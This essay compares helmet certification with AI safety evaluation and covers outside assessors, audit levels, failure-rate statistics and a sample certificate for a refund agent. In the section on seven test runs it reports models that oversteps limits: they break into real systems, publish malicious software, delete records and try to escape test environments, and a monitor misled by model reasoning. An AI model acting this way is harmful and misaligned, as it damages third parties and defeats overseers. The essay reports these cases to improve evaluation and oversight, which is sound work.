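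Outside evaluations do not always require heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later study probably involved more commercial secrets, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research.

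Anthropic's evaluators include METR and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

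Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, and if it invests $1 billion in evaluation, it will want developers to keep hiring it. Snell's income from helmet labels creates a similar conflict, though it collects small fees from many makers instead of relying on a few very large clients.

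### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. The fullest accounts of the terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's description of each project.

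| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
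| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detail about its contract with OpenAI. It takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

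The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the committee will learn about it but the public won't. Apollo's restriction is on what employees tell it, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

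Critics said these terms broke Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That rule could discourage employees who have a reason to worry from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

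The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But the pilots still give the public more than it had before, and Mowshowitz, who agrees with the critics, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work. He has more doubts about Goodfire's project, which looks to him like contract work. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to product development than to a check on behalf of the public.

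*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles is also that assessors should give it time to fix problems before publishing them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. For other findings, a delay mainly helps the company. Assessors' reports should at least record the results from both before and after the fix, so that readers can tell how often OpenAI's own checks failed.

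### A proposal for real audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for replacing these private deals. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 to promote frontier AI auditing. The paper has 47 other authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. Six of them are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some have a professional interest in more auditing.

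The plan would have auditors verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would look at the whole company, because a model can be dangerous before its release and testing the model alone may not show why.

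Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors recommend this level for frontier AI in general, and count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.
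- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers more of the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

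The levels measure how well the auditor has checked, not how safe the system is. An AAL-2 audit could find serious faults, and a harmless model might never have been audited. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's findings would tell buyers very little, and careless buyers could easily mistake the number for a safety grade.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of only confirming tests that the company had selected. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would accredit them and could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve the non-profit's standards. This body would be modelled on the board that has overseen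 American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s.

Deciding who should pay is harder. Accountants failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues take these cases as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor that specialised in frontier AI could hardly avoid this dependence, because there are so few developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Insurers are a promising source of money, because an insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when an approved system causes harm. But insurers would need a record of past losses to set sensible prices, and they have none for the gravest AI risks.

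The paper proposes that private organisations carry out most audits under government supervision. It argues that few governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models, and that a private system prevents one institution from controlling all oversight. The slow progress of the European standards supports the first argument. But Transluce has to ask developers for evidence that a government could compel them to hand over.

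Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone is ready for audits. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If auditors have to rely on judgement, Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can improve the methods. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment illustrate the problem. METR reported that its staff and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence, but few others can help because most of it is secret.

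Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about a model's hidden tendencies. An auditor can check simpler claims now, such as whether a company monitors all its internal agents or ran the tests it said it ran. Brundage and his co-authors would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically if, for example, the company changes the model. They warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, which suggests that several years is too long for a certificate to last.

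### Can a developer choose the easiest scheme?

A developer can't choose which laws to follow the way a helmet maker can choose whether to seek Snell's label. If it does business in California, New York and Europe, all three sets of rules may apply, and for some duties it will in effect have to meet the strictest. It can withhold a model from a strict market or sell a different version there, just as some motorcycle helmets sold in Europe differ from those sold in the United States. For a general-purpose model, losing the European market would usually cost more than the extra paperwork.

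But the laws leave gaps, because they cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues compared them in late 2025, before Illinois passed its law.

| Risk | Companies' own policies | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | Covered | Covered | Covered |
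| Harm from relationships with AI | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

A developer could comply with both state laws without checking whether its chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves. Other laws may cover that risk, and California has a separate one on companion chatbots. The European code is the broadest of the three, but it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it must find another way to satisfy the AI Act.

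Developers have much more freedom with private schemes. A company chooses its certification body, its assessors and, within limits, the questions they will ask. METR, for example, now works for the public under two sets of terms. Its staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, while at OpenAI they are studying one training run and perhaps the monitoring system. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic, that could be because it was able to look in more places. A developer that grants less access could therefore receive a report that lists fewer problems.

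There is no good evidence that OpenAI chose its assessors because they were lenient, and METR's critical findings at Anthropic suggest that METR is not. But even a strict assessor can produce a reassuring report if the terms of the assessment are narrow. The European rules could allow a milder version of this problem, because a maker that needs a notified body can usually choose which one to hire.

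### One standard or several

A common standard would limit this kind of shopping. If every assessor had the same access and had to answer the same questions, a customer could compare two developers' reports. Small developers would have one set of requirements to learn, and scarce experts would spend less time negotiating contracts. One label is also easier to understand than several, as a critic of Snell's split motorcycle standard pointed out.

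The main argument against a common standard is that a mistake in it affects everyone, as may have happened with the DOT time limits of 1973. AI researchers know less about what to measure than helmet engineers did then, so they are more likely to choose badly, and a measure written into law is slow to change. With several evaluators, one can notice what another missed. Virginia Tech, for example, found large differences between football helmets that had all passed NOCSAE's tests.

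Competition between certifiers can lower standards when developers choose and pay their evaluators, because the most demanding evaluator may get the least work. It is more likely to raise standards if someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, chooses the evaluator.

On balance, it makes sense to standardise the conditions of evaluation before the tests themselves. Every report could state who paid, which version the assessor examined, what access the company refused and what it redacted. None of this requires agreement on how to measure deception. Evaluators could then try different tests, and readers could judge how far to trust each result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has already published such a standard, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

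## Where helmets and AI systems differ, and what that means for an AI certificate

The table compares the five helmet disputes with AI evaluation.

| Case | Harm in view | What the test measures | Data on exposure | Who tests | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle helmet stiffness | Severe head injury | Peak g, often with a limit involving time | Crash studies that disagree about what riders' heads hit | Outside laboratories for ECE and Snell, makers for DOT | No good comparison of the labels |
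| DOT label | Death and severe head injury | Peak g and its duration, penetration, strap strength | Roadside counts of helmets worn | The maker; NHTSA checks about 40 models a year | Head injuries in 19% of injured drivers with certified helmets and 56% with novelty ones |
| Football standard | Skull fracture and death | Severity Index | Few measurements until sensors arrived | Makers until 2015, then an outside body | Deaths fell, partly because of new rules |
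| Virginia Tech stars | Concussion | Head acceleration, converted to risk | Sensors in players' helmets | A university laboratory | 31 to 85% fewer concussions in three studies of one better-rated helmet |
| Rotational tests | Brain injury from rotation | How fast or how abruptly the head turns | Reconstructed crashes | Laboratories with different rigs | None for anti-rotation liners |
| AI evaluations | Many, from cheating on tasks to help with weapons | Usually the share of runs that fail | Usage records, mostly private | Mostly the developer | Incident reports without rates |

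Helmet researchers learned most when they knew which product each injured person had used. In Baltimore they photographed the riders' helmets, and at eight colleges they knew which Riddell model each player wore. The Snell dispute produced plenty of crash data, but too few records that linked a helmet's label to the rider's injury. AI developers could keep better records because their systems can log every use, though AI systems are harder to certify than helmets in other ways.

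### Updates and new tools

Apart from wear, a helmet stays as the maker sold it. An AI developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, and a business that buys the product can rewrite its instructions or connect it to a payment system. New tools can matter more than a new model, because an agent that could only promise a refund by mistake can actually pay it once it has access to the payment system.

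*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with robots that keep learning. According to the paper, continuous learning and high autonomy strain existing safety testing methods, and models trained in simulations often fail to act as intended in the physical world. The paper still recommends mandatory testing and certification.

Helmets can change while their label stays the same, too. The Micro DOT Helmet Company switched manufacturers, and every later sample tested failed the penetration test. But that change affected only new helmets, while an AI update can reach every user at once. This also makes repairs faster. A recalled helmet may hang in a garage for years, whereas a developer can withdraw a faulty model from all its customers in a day if the model runs on the developer's own computers, though nobody can recall copies of a model released for anyone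 to download.

### Counting the injured

Hospitals and coroners record head injuries whether or not anyone is studying helmets. NHTSA describes a study of death certificates for 8,539 motorcyclists killed between 2000 and 2002. About 35 per cent of those who had worn helmets had a head injury, compared with about 51 per cent of those who hadn't.

Many AI harms leave no such record. A customer who gets wrong advice may never find out, and a hospital usually has no reason to record that a patient consulted a chatbot. Other harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, may never have happened. Football players were already dying when NOCSAE published its standard, so it could check whether deaths fell afterward, but nobody should wait for a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

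A certifier can check its test against real harm only if the harm is fairly common and leaves evidence. For harms that are rare or leave no evidence, a certificate can still report how a system behaved in a test, but the link between that behaviour and safety remains an assumption.

### Seven test runs that reached real systems

Unlike helmet foam, an AI model takes in information about its surroundings, so it may behave differently when they look like a test. If it does, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about real use. Models have also mistaken real use for a test, which caused harm in 2026 when models attacked real systems and described them as part of a test.

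Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven test runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In each run, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

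| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a password or key leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | A replica of the whole internet, until it recognised that the target was real |
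| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after trying to abandon the task | Machines connected with the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the real internet a simulation. By September, it concluded that the models had also explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

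A certifier should therefore treat a model's explanation of its behaviour with caution. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems relied too heavily on Mythos 5's reasoning. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed it.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incident and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described its situation as fake in some way, so the experiment can't establish what the newer models would do to a real company. Helmet laboratories don't have this problem because striking a steel anvil is a real impact, just as striking a kerb is.

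The ranking of models also depended on the scenario. In the first simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 27 per cent of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. In a second, which tempted models to break out of a closed test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. The company has since added such a test, but it considers designing evaluations that represent real use an unsolved problem.

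The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's products, which such tests normally omit to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic found that a filter used in its products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the tested configuration was more dangerous than the one on sale. It thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. These are the developer's judgements of its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

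Seven bad runs can't be turned into a failure rate. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records, but most came from activities in which the same failure could not have happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 records in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it missed one of the four incidents.

According to the assessment, Anthropic's alignment tests didn't clearly distinguish two versions of Mythos 5, which matters particularly for certification. The first version practised on impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second didn't, and Anthropic also discouraged it from asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the tests, but scores had varied by as much between earlier training runs. Staff found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that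 removing the practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

### What 1,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose a tester puts an agent through 1,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

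(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If an agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than about 0.3 per cent of the time. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At 10 million uses a day, a 0.3 per cent failure rate means 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials can't rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

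By this calculation, if NHTSA's four samples of a helmet model all pass, that rules out only failure rates above about 53 per cent. But a helmet test also produces a reading, which indicates how close the helmet came to failing. The highest peak that Bendig and Wietholter recorded was 219 g, and repeated readings varied by less than 8.5 per cent, so another sound helmet of the same model is very unlikely to exceed 400 g. When an AI agent correctly refuses a refund, the tester usually can't tell how close the agent came to paying. Recording near misses, such as a payment the agent prepared and then cancelled, would provide some of that information.

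The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because testers often repeat a small number of scenarios. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester really has 20 trials. The limit then rises from 0.3 to 14 per cent. In less extreme cases, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

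effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the total, *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth about 39, and the limit is a little over 7 per cent.

Opus 4.7's four bad runs all came from the same exercise, and in each one the model attacked the same company, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Failures in real use can also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Once someone publishes a trick that works on one copy, thousands of people can try it on the others.

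### A failure rate fixed in advance

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on a measured failure rate. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable but set no numerical limit. Under their method, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of inputs to which it applies, *ε*. Testing then determines whether the system stays within the limit.

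Their main example is a car's automatic braking system, which must recognise pedestrians.

1. The developer draws a random set of images that the system classifies correctly.
2. It makes many slightly altered copies of each image, adding glare, lens scratches or electronic noise.
3. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
4. It checks whether these figures follow a bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they don't. From the curve it calculates how often a wrong answer would win.
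5. It averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step uses near misses to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe directly, so it gets more information from each trial than a count of passes does. Levy and Perl combine conditions by multiplying the failure probability in each one by how often that condition occurs and adding the results, as in Virginia Tech's STAR score. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

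The method is less suitable for a customer-service agent. When Levy and colleagues tested language models with typing errors, the figures often failed to follow a bell curve. The estimates were still accurate in two checks (94.44 and 93.94 per cent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84), but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest changing or narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits, and stating what the certificate leaves out. Choosing inputs to fit the curve could produce a certificate that doesn't cover what customers actually type.

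The method can also miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. An agent that can pay refunds will face all three problems.

Their example also sets an unrealistic limit. They borrow a figure of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, and allow for sampling error with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 99 per cent confident that the error is less than *t*, the formula requires

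*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

images. For an error of one in a billion, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the number in advance, and that the formula is conservative, but they don't give the result. They also compare a limit per hour with a failure rate per image, although a camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. They present the example as a proof of concept and leave tests of a real braking system to future work.

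The first stage of Levy and Perl's plan is useful even without this particular test, because it would require an authority to decide publicly how much failure is acceptable before anyone saw the results. By contrast, NOCSAE was guided by what existing helmets could do, both when it tightened its limit in 1998 and when it relaxed its planned youth limit in 2022.

### A certificate for a customer-service agent

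A hypothetical online shop has an AI agent that answers questions, changes orders and pays refunds of up to $200. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a week. All figures for the shop are invented. A certificate for this agent could have seven clauses.

> 1. Harm. This certificate covers only two kinds of harm: an unauthorised refund, charge or change to an order, and the disclosure of a customer's personal data to someone else.

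This certificate has to list what it doesn't cover, because parents thought a football helmet's NOCSAE mark covered concussion. Improper refunds and privacy breaches both leave traces in payment or access records, so the certificate can be checked later. A business still needs separate evidence about everything else, such as how the agent treats a distressed customer. Buyers may also ignore the exclusions, as many parents evidently did. Calling the certificate a "refund and privacy certificate" would help more than a warning in small print.

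> 2. **Exposure-weighted tests.** The tests must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent causes no more than 500 of these failures per million conversations. The tester weights the results to match the shop's current mix of conversations. A public authority sets the limit before testing begins.

This clause follows the method that Rowson and colleagues used for hockey helmets. The tests should also reflect how things go wrong in practice. *Equestrian STAR* explains that Virginia Tech bases each rating on how people injure their heads in that sport, and includes off-centre blows because they matter for concussion. For the shop, this means building tests from past complaints and frauds.

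| Kind of conversation | Share of real use | Trials | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 90% | 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 90 |
| Refund or change of order | 9.5% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 245 |
| Attempt to enter another customer's account | 0.5% | 3,000 | 60 | 2.5% | 125 |
| Total | 100% | 36,000 | 63 | | 460 |

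The agent passes because 460 is below 500. Adding up three limits is a rough method. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so the tester would need thousands of different conversations. With only 3,000 ordinary questions, the first row would contribute 900 instead of 90, and the agent would fail for lack of evidence. Much of the testing effort therefore goes into the conversations that seem safest.

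The weights are the weakest part of this clause, because attackers can change them. A helmet's poor performance against kerbs doesn't make riders hit kerbs more often, but fraudsters return to a method that works. If attempts to enter other accounts rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent of conversations, their contribution would rise from 125 to 1,250, and the agent would far exceed the limit without having changed.

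> 3. An outside tester writes new trials for each round and does not show them to the developer or the shop beforehand. The tester runs some of them through ordinary customer accounts.

Dexter Ford and David Thom kept their tests secret from helmet makers. *The Helmet Update* (2005), the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's newsletter, called Ford's article the best of its kind "in years". But five brands sent no helmets, so an AI certificate has to make such tests compulsory. Testers should use ordinary accounts to check what customers really get from an AI system, just as NHTSA buys helmets in shops.

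Each new trial costs money, and a tester short of funds may run fewer. Ultimate Motorcycling's *2021 DOT Certified Helmet Performance Testing Update* found that NHTSA's 2020 sample was less than half the size of its 2015 sample. The shop should therefore pay into a fund for a fixed number of trials before the round begins.

The developer could reasonably object that it can't defend itself against a faulty test it has never seen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a spring review flagged over 10 per cent of the company's training environments for problems including broken tasks and ways to cheat. A test writer will make similar mistakes. After each round, a second tester should review any disputed trial, and the first should publish the trials it no longer intends to use.

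> 4. **Exact configuration.** The certificate applies to one version of the model, with the instructions, tools, spending limits, memory settings and safeguards listed in an annex. Before each round, the tester checks that the system matches the list.

American law already requires part of this for motorcycle helmets. The label must give the maker's name, the size, and the month and year of manufacture (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Even those details may not identify what is inside. The Shoei helmet, for example, has one version for Paris and another for Dallas. Anthropic adopted the check before testing, among other practices, after its incidents. It also advises testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to tell the model directly what it must not do.

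If running and grading a trial costs 10 cents, a round of 36,000 trials costs $3,600, compared with the roughly $2,000 that NHTSA paid per helmet model. A shop that changed its agent every week would spend about $187,000 a year on testing. More seriously, the shop might delay a security repair to avoid the expense. It should be able to install urgent repairs at once and keep a provisional certificate for 14 days while the tester repeats the trials most likely to be affected.

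> 5. Field reporting. Each month the shop publishes the number of conversations of each kind and the number of confirmed failures. An outside auditor checks the figures against complaints, payment records and access records.

Without such records, nobody would know whether the tests predicted anything. Hurt's team had too few labelled helmets to compare Snell with DOT. Reading a random sample of conversations wouldn't be enough for the shop, because the failures in the table suggest a true rate of about 195 per million, and at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain a failure only about one time in five. Payment records can reveal failures much faster. When auditors do read conversations, they should judge what the agent did before they read its explanation, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

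Customers lose some privacy under this clause, and the shop has to pay for the audit. The clause may also penalise honest shops, because a shop that investigates every complaint will report more failures than one that doesn't. Recorded concussions rose similarly as people became more aware of them. An auditor who applies the same checks to every shop can reduce this bias, but some shops' customers will still complain more readily than customers of other shops.

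> 6. Expiry. The certificate lasts six months. It ends sooner if the configuration changes, except for urgent repairs under clause 4, or if the current mix of conversations would raise the total in clause 2 above 500.

Helmet certificates and ratings can remain in use after they are out of date. In 2010 players were still wearing about 70,000 football helmets certified to a limit that NOCSAE had replaced in the 1990s, and Fox kept advertising a five-star rating for its bicycle helmet after the rating had dropped to three. The rule about the mix of conversations is strict enough that if attempts to enter other accounts rose from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, the total would reach about 510 and the certificate would end.

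A shop with a stable, safe agent would have to pay for a full test twice a year, which would be hardest on small companies. It could fairly complain that six months is arbitrary, since nobody has measured how quickly an AI test result goes out of date. Field reports could supply the missing evidence, and the authority could let certificates last longer if old results turned out to predict failures as well as new ones.

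> 7. Withdrawal. If the auditor confirms 70 or more failures in any week of 100,000 conversations, the certificate is suspended automatically. Within 24 hours, the shop must stop the agent from paying refunds or opening accounts, and it must tell the affected customers. If the agent has not passed a new test within 30 days, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

RideApart counted 72 DOT helmets that failed performance tests over six years, but only 12 recalls. Snell can act faster because it can stop selling its labels. The threshold of 70 failures a week allows for some chance variation, as Snell's gentler retest does. An agent exactly at the limit would average 50 failures a week and reach 70 about once every four years.

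To comply, the shop must keep enough trained staff to take over refunds at a day's notice, which uses up part of what the agent saved it. The clause also gives the shop and the auditor a reason to find fewer failures, because the shop wants to keep its agent running and an auditor who confirms the seventieth failure may lose a client. The authority that sets the limit should therefore choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all certified companies.
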